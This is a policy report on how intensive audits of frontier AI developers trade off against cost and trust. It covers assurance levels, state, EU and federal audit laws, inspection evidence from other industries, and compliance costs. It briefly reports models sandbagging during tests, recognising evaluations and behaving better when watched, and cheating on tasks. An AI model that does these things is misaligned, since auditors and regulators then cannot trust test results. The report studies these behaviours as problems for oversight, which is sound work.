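# How intensive auditing of frontier AI developers trades off against cost, trust and innovation

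## What audit intensity means and what the law now requires

In an AI audit, someone outside the company checks whether a developer's claims are accurate and whether its practices meet a stated standard. Other industries have long used outside checks, such as accountants auditing a company's books and laboratories testing consumer products, because a company knows much more than the people who depend on it and has reasons to look good. Lawmakers have begun to include audits in the rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

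Such audits can be light or heavy. At the light end, a small outside team tests a model for a few weeks a year. At the heavy end, auditors have permanent access to everything, including the models, the computers that train them, the records of decisions and the staff. Heavier auditing should find more, but it also costs more, exposes more secrets and requires more patience from the people being audited, so a regulator needs some way to judge how much to require.

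### Audits, monitoring and who answers to whom

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of what an audit of an AI company would involve. It includes both verification and evaluation in an audit. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run. Evaluation means measuring something, such as whether a model can write working code to break into a computer. Plenty of outsiders already evaluate AI models through the public product, but an audit in this sense also needs non-public information, because many of the facts that bear on safety never appear in the product.

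Monitoring is continuing observation of a company's conduct, while an audit is an examination at one time. An outside body conducts an audit if it visits every January to check whether the company followed its own release procedure last year. It would be monitoring the company if software alerted it whenever the company changed the safety filters on a live model. The most demanding proposals combine the two, which makes them harder to tell apart.

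The developer usually chooses the auditor, pays it and controls its access, while the regulators, customers, insurers and members of the public who rely on the result are not part of the arrangement. Making the fee independent of the findings helps, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still suspect that next year's contract or access depends on a favourable report. They want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which the auditor does not depend on the company it audits.

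A regulated company is also in a different position from a contracted provider, such as a firm that a government pays to run job training. As the firm's customer, the government can write inspection rights into the contract, withhold payment, or give the work to somebody else next time, and the contract specifies what the firm owes. A frontier developer earns most of its money from other customers. The state's power over it comes from statute, through fines or a bar on operating, and without a contract, somebody has to supply the standard for the auditor to apply. A provider that finds the oversight unbearable can stop bidding, but a developer can escape only by leaving the jurisdiction or staying under the legal thresholds, and neither is attractive to a company that wants to be at the frontier.

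### What makes an audit more or less intensive

Frequency is the simplest part of audit intensity, and it should depend on how fast the thing being audited changes. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. They would use automated monitoring for the behaviour of live models, which changes too quickly for either kind of review.

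Audit intensity also depends on depth of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Gray-box access lets the auditor examine some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. Access to the company itself also varies in depth. An auditor who reads the log of who objected to a release and then interviews those people has deeper access than one who reads only the safety policy.

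Breadth is whether the auditor looks at one model or at the whole company. A careful test of one model can support a badly wrong conclusion about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake of judging the whole by one part an abstraction error. For example, a company may apply its safeguards to the product it sells but neglect them on a stronger model that only its own researchers use, and testing the product more intensively will not reveal this.

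Continuous auditing differs somewhat from frequent auditing, because even twelve audits a year leave gaps, and the company knows when those gaps fall. Audit conclusions about AI also go out of date, in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. The proposed remedy is a certificate that lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapses or drops to a lower grade when one of them changes.

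The last element of audit intensity is what happens after a bad finding. The report might go only to the board, or the company might have to publish it, pay a fine or hold back a release. These consequences belong in any definition of intensity because without them, even a very thorough audit gives a company little reason to make expensive fixes.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence each audit can support, with almost no regard to consequences. Audits become longer, deeper, broader and more continuous with each level.

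| Level | Duration | Typical access | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a small number of months | Black-box queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Achievable now; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews across teams | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
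| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; full access to the organisation; short-notice inspections of sites | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels are easiest to tell apart by what the auditor still takes on trust. At AAL-1 that is nearly everything the company states about itself. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, makes some deliberate attempts to get the model to misbehave (red-teaming), reads the documents on offer and asks key staff who reports to whom. This can catch dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, safeguards that fail in basic ways, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. It cannot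 catch capabilities that take skill to draw out of the model, differences between the paperwork and what people do, or deliberate concealment. The authors concede that some other fields would not call this an audit at all, but they include it because it is still better than self-assessment.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The team repeats a sample of the company's own tests to check the results. It looks inside the model for signs of sandbagging (performing below its real ability during a test) and checks statistically that the model under audit is the one customers are using. It also uses interviews and decision records to learn how releases get approved in practice. These methods expose negligence and a habit of reporting only flattering test results. The auditor must still trust that the sampled areas resemble the rest and that nobody is actively lying,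 so an AAL-2 audit can miss problems in areas it did not sample, secret training runs and competent fraud.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. Auditors stay for years, review major decisions as managers make them, and run automated monitoring of models and computing use. They should detect most corner-cutting, as well as an undisclosed large training run if someone keeps adequate records of computing use. They still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A company that could corrupt the equipment, or collude with several parties at once, might escape detection. At this level, someone other than the developer also has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report.

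At AAL-4, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Their methods come partly from arms control. Independent teams with nothing in common check the same areas, inspectors arrive unannounced, whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power, and technicians take sample chips apart to look for tampering. These methods should detect even fairly small hidden training runs. The remaining blind spots are evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, though they think domestic regulators could eventually need it too.

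They recommend levels well below the top of their scale. AAL-1 would be the minimum for frontier AI in general, and the leading developers would reach AAL-2 soon. As an example of leading developers, they give companies that, within the past year, built a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. Beyond this, they decline to say who should face which level. They write that costs rise with the level because each step takes more of the auditors' and the company's time, and that a lower level can be the right choice where a mistaken audit would do little harm.

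The scale is useful as a vocabulary, but its readiness dates are less certain. They are based on judgement, and the later ones depend on large investments starting soon. Many contributors also work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in there being more of this work, though that does not make them wrong. The date for AAL-2 has now passed, and Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given some outside evaluators deep access, so at least that estimate can be checked.

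The scale also combines features, such as breadth, depth and frequency, that a legislature can set separately. A law could require audits that are broad but shallow, or deep but rare, and the first audit mandate for frontier developers does roughly this.

### Illinois

That mandate is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, which made Illinois the first American state to require third-party audits of AI developers, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes.

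The audit duty falls on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law's requirements take effect in two stages, which summaries sometimes blur. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower protections and the duty to file a disclosure statement with the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to comply.

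From then on, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay the auditor if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier-model safety. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, unredacted, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

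The signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper observes that the Act does not define "internal controls". The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy, but DLA Piper finds no explicit right for them to see the full report. The Act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected some full copies to reach the state anyway.

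The standard that the auditor measures compliance against matters more than any of this. The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which obliges the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from internal use, but the section does not dictate what the developer commits to on each. An auditor can therefore report that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was good enough. Because the company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it also has a reason to promise less. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Brundage and colleagues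 would have auditors also look at ordinary malfunctions and at social harms such as addiction.

The Illinois law goes past AAL-1 in breadth, because the framework has to cover all of a developer's frontier models, including those used internally. Auditors' access to documents could come close to AAL-2 if they interpret "reasonably necessary" broadly. But the audit provision contains no explicit right to test a model, and without testing an auditor would lack even the main method of AAL-1. The law doesn't require continuous monitoring either. The closest requirement is that developers send the state a summary, by default every three months, of their own assessments of risk from internal use.

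The penalties are light for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the duty covers, and a later one costs at most $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue. Publicity may well hurt a company more than the fine. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in court.

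### California and New York

California and New York, the other two American states with frontier AI laws, do not require audits of developers, according to Cooley. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's maximum penalties are the same as those in Illinois, while California does not raise its maximum for repeat violations. The documents that developers must publish under both laws would give a future auditor something to check.

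California has since started to regulate auditors through SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that the law does not require any developer to engage an "independent verification organisation" or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in the state. A release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also describes the framework as voluntary.

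SB 813 requires a state agency to set, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for recognising competent and independent auditors and the procedure for withdrawing recognition from bad ones. It gives developers one mild incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Its companion, AB 1405, is stricter and applies to auditors. According to the digest of the signed version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while they audit it, or audit a company in which they have an interest likely to impair their judgement. The state does not require anyone to buy these audits, but Justine Gluck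 of the Future of Privacy Forum, speaking to MLex (2026), sees the two laws as infrastructure for audit requirements still to come.

### The European Union and the White House Accord

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified outside evaluators assess models with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. This commitment is closer to AAL-1 than to an audit of a company.

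The EU's AI Act underlies the Code, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so unlike the Illinois fines, they can rise with a company's turnover. The Commission can examine a model in depth when it decides to, but these powers do not amount to a standing annual audit.

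The White House Accord is voluntary, and a developer that ignored it would break no law by doing so.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the proposal that would raise audit intensity most, is still a bill. Sponsors from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), its lead sponsor, describes duties that rise with the size of the developer. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from Amuse on X that calls for changes to the bill, describes the tiers. Large developers would face annual audits of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation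 for ongoing assessment.

That organisation would judge whether the framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Illinois audit does not cover this question, and assessing it would stop developers from doing well by promising little. It is also much harder to answer, since nobody has yet agreed what level is acceptable or how to show that a company has met it. OpenAI supports the audit requirement without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House work on the subject, thinks third-party audits are insufficient on their own and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

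In mid-September the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December. The office of the other lead sponsor, Lori Trahan, told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could replace the Illinois audit before the first one takes place in 2028. If Congress does nothing, American law will require only one kind of audit of frontier developers, an annual check on whether the company did what it said it would.

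## What additional audits detect and deter

Auditing a developer has three possible benefits. An auditor may find a fault that the developer didn't know about and is glad to fix, such as a safety filter that fails when the user writes in Welsh. The prospect of an audit may deter a manager from cutting corners. Insurers, customers and governments may also learn from the auditor's report how safe the developer is, which is useful even when the findings are good. Extra auditing doesn't increase these benefits at the same rate, and some kinds add very little to any of them.

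### How detection grows with each audit

Suppose a developer's systems contain a particular fault, and any one audit has a 0.3 chance of finding it (a figure chosen only for illustration). Two independent audits both miss the fault with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which leaves a 0.51 chance that at least one of them finds it. For n audits, the formula is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.3)^n

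If each audit has a 30 per cent chance of catching a fault that earlier audits missed, the chance of finding it is 30 per cent with one audit, 51 per cent with two, 66 per cent with three and 76 per cent with four. The second audit adds 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the fourth 10, because each leaves less for the next to catch. Reaching 95 per cent would take nine audits. A single audit with a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault does about as well as two of the weaker ones.

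Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that auditors fail independently of one another. They are likely to miss the same things, since they may run the same published tests on the same version of a model and read the same documents, chosen by the company. They also come from a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

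Suppose that all the audits share a method that can detect only half of all faults, and that each audit catches each of those 60 per cent of the time. The first audit still has a 0.3 chance of catching a fault picked at random, but later audits catch far fewer of the remaining faults than before.

| Number of audits | Chance of detection, independent audits | Chance of detection, shared method |
|---|---|---|
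| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

With the shared method, the fourth audit adds about two points, and no number of audits will get past 0.50.

If the third audit instead had deeper access, it would raise detection from 0.42 to 0.57, even if it found only three in ten of the faults that the shared method can't detect and none of the others. Another audit of the old kind would raise detection only to 0.47. An undisclosed training run is one fault that the shared method can't detect, because no test of the product will reveal it. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An auditor needs the original logs to check this.

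The formula also assumes that the fault doesn't change, but developers keep changing their models and creating new faults. Frequent audits therefore have a second use, because they shorten the time that a fault lasts. With annual audits, a new fault exists for an average of six months before the next audit. With two audits a year the average is three months, and with four it is six weeks. The first extra audit therefore cuts the average by three months, and the next two together cut it by another six weeks. If each audit independently has only a 0.3 chance of finding the fault, the average fault lasts about two years and ten months under annual audits and eight and a half months under quarterly ones. This reduction matters most for the parts of a system that change fastest.

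### When misconduct pays

Detecting a fault is enough if the developer wants to fix it, but not if the developer chose to allow it. For example, a manager who skips a test to meet a launch date already knows about the omission that an audit would detect.

The economist Gary Becker analysed this sort of choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an essay that doesn't take obedience to the law for granted. In the simplest version of his theory, a person compares what they would gain from an offence with the punishment they can expect. Misconduct does not pay when

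probability of detection × penalty > gain

Additional audits deter violations by raising the probability of detection. The expected penalty is that probability multiplied by the size of the penalty, so each additional audit deters less when the maximum penalty is low.

A hypothetical developer could make $10 million by releasing a model two weeks early, without the tests that its safety framework promises. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so one audit with a 0.3 chance of catching the violation creates an expected penalty of $300,000. Four independent audits, each with the same chance, would raise that to $760,000, and audits certain to catch it would raise it to $1 million, a tenth of the gain. To deter the release, the penalty would have to exceed about $33 million with one audit or $13 million with four.

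Better detection could more easily change a company's decision under European Union rules, where the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, so a 0.3 chance of detection would carry an expected penalty of up to $90 million.

Besides paying fines, the developer may lose customers, face lawsuits or have trouble hiring, and the manager responsible may lose their job. Illinois requires developers to publish audit summaries, which could trigger some of these losses if they are clear enough for anyone to act on. Whistleblowers, journalists and accidents would expose some misconduct even without audits, so estimates of how much audits increase detection should count only the cases that would otherwise have been missed.

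Under Becker's condition, only the product of probability and penalty matters, so a government could audit very rarely and set enormous fines, which would be much cheaper than auditing often. This approach has limits because a company can't pay more than it has, auditors sometimes accuse the innocent, and courts may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for a paperwork failure. The bigger problem for AI is that audits that don't take place find no faults and give outsiders no information. Deterrence alone supports higher penalties at least as much as more audits, so the case for carrying out audits has to rest largely on the faults they find and the information they produce.

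### Factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on what extra inspections achieve comes from older industries, and it is mixed. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories, rather than letting the regulator decide where to send the extra inspections as it normally would. Compliance with the emission limits rose only slightly.

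Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. The regulator already had some idea which factories were the worst and concentrated on them. Half the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits. In simulations based on a model of the regulator's behaviour, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

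The threefold difference comes from the model, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits, which the experiment measured directly. It still suggests that even poor information about pollution helped the regulator a lot in choosing where to inspect. The researchers conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

### Workplaces in California

Random inspections did much better in California. The state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval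 of 2.1 to 17.7 per cent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent, with an interval of about 8 to 51 per cent.

Levine (2012) testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that the improvement appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. He estimated very roughly that one inspection was worth $230,000 over that time, at firms averaging 34 employees. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs. About 4.4 per cent of inspected firms had closed by 2006, against 5.6 per cent of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates are not precise enough to exclude some harm, particularly to sales, where the interval runs from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent.

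The study was a little weaker than the clinical trial Levine compared it to. A US Department of Labor evidence review rated its quality as "moderate". The regulator chose workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to inspect, and the comparison group may have included firms they skipped. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring.

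The researchers also counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than company logs, because inspectors often make a company keep better logs, which can raise the number of recorded injuries. Levine mentions that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Anyone measuring the effect of AI audits would face the same problem, since a rise in reported incidents in the first year of compulsory audits could mean the audits are working.

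The study provides little evidence about deterrence in Becker's sense. It measures what happened at workplaces after an inspection, and Levine told the subcommittee that it couldn't capture how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. The gains probably came from employers fixing what the inspector found, learning from the visit, or paying more attention to safety for a while.

### Banks under closer supervision

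Bank supervision more closely resembles intensive AI auditing. American supervisors used to examine a bank at one point in time, typically once a year. Since the 1990s they have moved towards meeting managers frequently, analysing internal reports and asking how the bank manages risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied whether banks that get more of this attention are safer.

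Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so simply comparing heavily supervised banks with others would mislead. To avoid this problem, the researchers used an accident of geography. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises banks through twelve districts whose boundaries date from 1913, and each district concentrates on its largest banks. A bank that ranks fourth in size in a district of small banks therefore gets more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks eleventh in another district. The researchers matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014.

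In a draft revised in 2019, Hirtle and colleagues report that the top-ranked banks received about twice as many supervisory hours as the matched banks. Their earnings were 40 per cent less volatile, and their profits and growth were no worse. Their share of bad loans was 25 per cent lower, but this evidence was weaker, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The benefits were largest in downturns, when a bank failure would do most harm. The researchers estimate that 20 per cent more supervisory time goes with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in earnings volatility. This estimate is an average, so it doesn't show at what point further hours stop helping.

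Being among the largest banks in a district could bring other advantages, such as weaker competition, and the researchers can't entirely rule these out. They also had to leave out the very largest banks, which had no equivalent in another district, and there were too few bank failures to study directly. The shortage of failures will be a bigger problem for anyone evaluating AI audits, because the Illinois law is aimed at catastrophes that may never happen with or without an audit. Evaluators would have to rely on near misses, broken safeguards and other indirect signs of risk.

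### Why extra inspections worked better in some places

These studies measured different outcomes in different industries, so any explanation of the gap between their results involves some guesswork. Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result in Gujarat to targeting, since the factories that most needed a visit were already getting several. This explanation fits the other two studies reasonably well. California chose firms at random, but only in dangerous industries, and the comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection. The study therefore measured something close to the value of a first visit, where the gain is largest under the detection formula. Bank supervisors could follow their suspicions, and they spent two to three times as many hours on the banks they rated riskiest as on those they rated safest.

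A second possible reason is that some repairs benefit the company that makes them. An employer with fewer injuries pays less for insurance and loses fewer working days, so an inspector who points out an unguarded machine may be helping the owner. By contrast, a factory that cuts its emissions mostly helps its neighbours. AI developers have faults of both kinds. A developer will want to know if thieves could copy its model weights. It has much less to gain from learning that its newest model needs another month of tests for risks that would fall mainly on other people, so getting it to run those tests depends more on the penalty.

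Bank supervisors can also make a bank respond. They issue confidential orders with a timetable, then track progress. If the bank is slow to comply, they can make the order public, impose fines, or restrict growth, dividends and mergers. Liberty Street Economics, a research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes work that links formal enforcement actions to later falls in bank risk. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, cite education research in which incentives produced much of the effect of programmes that combined them with monitoring. They also warn that a factory inspected for air pollution may put its waste into water or solids instead. A developer whose auditors look only at released models might similarly move its riskier work to internal models.

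There are few enough frontier developers that auditors can visit all of them, but they have to choose what to examine at each one. The Gujarat result suggests that doubling the number of randomly sampled test logs would achieve little, and that the extra hours should go to whatever already looks suspicious, such as a release that several employees opposed. Auditors would still need some random checks to find out whether they were suspicious of the wrong things.

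### What outsiders learn from a clean audit

An accurate audit report is useful even if the developer changes nothing in response. Brundage and colleagues argue that uncertainty about whether AI systems are trustworthy discourages people from using them where they would help and makes their use more likely where they are dangerous. A reliable audit could correct both mistakes. The more likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one, the more an outsider should learn from a clean result.

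Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has a serious fault, and an audit with a 30 per cent chance of catching it finds nothing. If auditors never raise false alarms, the insurer should lower its estimate to 15 per cent, which hardly justifies cutting the premium. Four clean audits would lower it to 6 per cent if they were independent, but only to 11 per cent if they shared the limited method in the table above. The danger is that an insurer that overrates the audit will underestimate the risk. If it believed that a single audit catches nine faults in ten, it would put the risk at about 2 per cent after one clean report.

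Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of detection for AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She thinks results are getting less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of many interacting agents, because these systems have more sources of variation.

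Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. This is one of the worst blind spots for auditors to share, because a model that can tell a test from real use may pass every auditor's test for the same reason. Ten clean results would then provide little more evidence than one.

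A more ordinary weakness is lack of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release, but got four and cut back what it tested. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse.

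The tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, counts them among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models, though he says it is hard to know at any given time whether they are sufficient. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing it to pursue a long-term goal. A bad result is also easier to interpret than a good one. If an evaluator gets a model to help with a dangerous experiment, that shows the model can help, even if the test was crude.

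More intensive auditing can fix some but not all of these problems. Giving SecureBio four weeks instead of four days would probably have helped far more than hiring a second team for another four days. But extra time won't stop a model from recognising a test, so auditors also need other kinds of evidence, such as records of what the model did in real use or internal signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

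Auditing a company's conduct depends much less on the science of evaluation than testing a model does. An auditor with access to the company's records and staff can establish with fair confidence whether it ran the tests it promised and who approved the release. The Illinois audit will mostly cover questions like these, so a clean result should be more reliable, within its narrow scope, than a clean result from a model test.

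## What audits cost developers and auditors

A developer often spends more on its own work for an audit than on the auditor's fee, which is the most visible cost. Its staff have to find documents, answer questions and sometimes change how they keep records, and a release may have to wait until the auditors finish. Taxpayers also pay for someone to check that the auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues think automation could reduce some of these costs but not eliminate them.

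### The main costs

Audit fees mostly pay for the auditors' hours, so deeper, broader and more frequent audits cost more. Part of the fee is fixed, because a new audit team has to learn how the company works before it can test much.

Preparing for an audit takes the most work in the first year. To show an Illinois auditor that it followed its own safety framework, a developer needs a record of who ran each promised test, when, and what happened next. A company that never kept such records has to design a system for them and persuade busy people to use it. In later years, it mostly has to maintain that system.

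The staff time an audit takes is worth more to the developer than the wages paid for it. The people who can explain how a model was trained, or who have access to its weights, are usually the people the company most needs for other work. If a security engineer spends a week taking auditors through the access controls instead of repairing them, the company pays the week's wages and is also less secure than it would otherwise have been.

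Testing also uses computing power that the developer could sell or use for training. The amount grows with the number of models, the length of the tasks and the number of repeats. White-box work will usually have to run on the developer's own machines, because a copy of the weights held by an auditor could also be stolen.

Secure access costs a lot to set up but little for each visit. The developer may need a guarded room, monitored laptops, restricted accounts and background checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A developer that has offered only black-box access would have to put most of this in place before its first deeper audit.

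Several laws may require overlapping audits. In a hypothetical case where one audit takes 1,000 hours of staff time, including 700 spent assembling records that any auditor would want, three separate audits would take 3,000 hours, while three that share those records would take 1,600. A developer that answers to Illinois, the European Union and perhaps Congress would therefore have a strong reason to want one set of records that satisfies all three.

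Overseeing the auditors also costs money. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, inspects their work, sets standards and disciplines offenders. California's new registry of AI auditors is a small step toward similar oversight. Much of the cost of a body like the PCAOB doesn't depend on how many audits it oversees, so the cost per audit will be high while there are few frontier developers.

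| Cost | How it behaves as audits intensify | Burden on a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees | Fixed part, then rises with hours | Heavier as a share of revenue |
| Preparation and records | Large at first, smaller later | Heavier, especially if it starts with few records |
| Research and security staff | Rises with depth and frequency | Heavier, because fewer people can answer the questions |
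| Computing power for tests | Rises with the number of tests and models | Heavier if it must run the same tests |
| Secure access | Jumps when auditors first need model internals | Heavier, because the set-up cost is mostly fixed |
| Delay | Rises only if work has to wait for the audit | Roughly in proportion to sales, unless customers leave |
| Duplicate audits | Rises with the number of separate regimes | Heavier if it sells in as many places |
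| Overseeing auditors | Mostly fixed | None, unless the regulator charges developers |

### What companies paid under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-measured precedent is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. The resemblance to the Illinois audit is fairly close, since that audit also covers internal controls. But accountants agree much more than AI auditors do on what a good control looks like, so the accounting figures are a better guide to how costs vary than to how large they will be for AI.

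An association of financial executives surveyed 217 companies and found that their first year of Sarbanes-Oxley compliance cost an average of $4.36 million, against the $3.14 million they had expected, according to CIO Insight's *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive*. Consultants, software and auditors' fees accounted for most of the overrun.

The fullest survey came from economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. The SEC (2009) wanted to know whether reforms made in 2007 had reduced the burden. It had given managers guidance on how to assess their controls, and it had approved a new auditing standard that dropped procedures the PCAOB considered unnecessary. About 35 per cent of the companies responded, compared with around 5 per cent in most earlier surveys on the subject. For companies subject to both parts of section 404, the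 costs were:

| Cost per company | Year before the reforms | Year after | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Median total | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $905,000 |
| Median audit fee for internal controls | $358,000 | $311,000 | $275,000 |
| Median fee to other outside firms | $100,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 |

The mean fell by 19 per cent in the first comparison. SEC staff also interviewed 30 people who use company accounts, such as lenders and analysts, and most said the benefits they got from section 404 had not changed much over time. The sample is small, but it suggests that under the old standard companies had been paying for work that few readers of the accounts valued.

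The largest cost was staff time, which could exceed half the total. The economists valued each hour at $121, the rate for a junior accountant. At that rate, half of the average total cost after the reforms would pay for about 9,600 hours, or nearly five people working full time. The same hours would cost an AI developer more, because some would come from people who earn many times what a junior accountant does.

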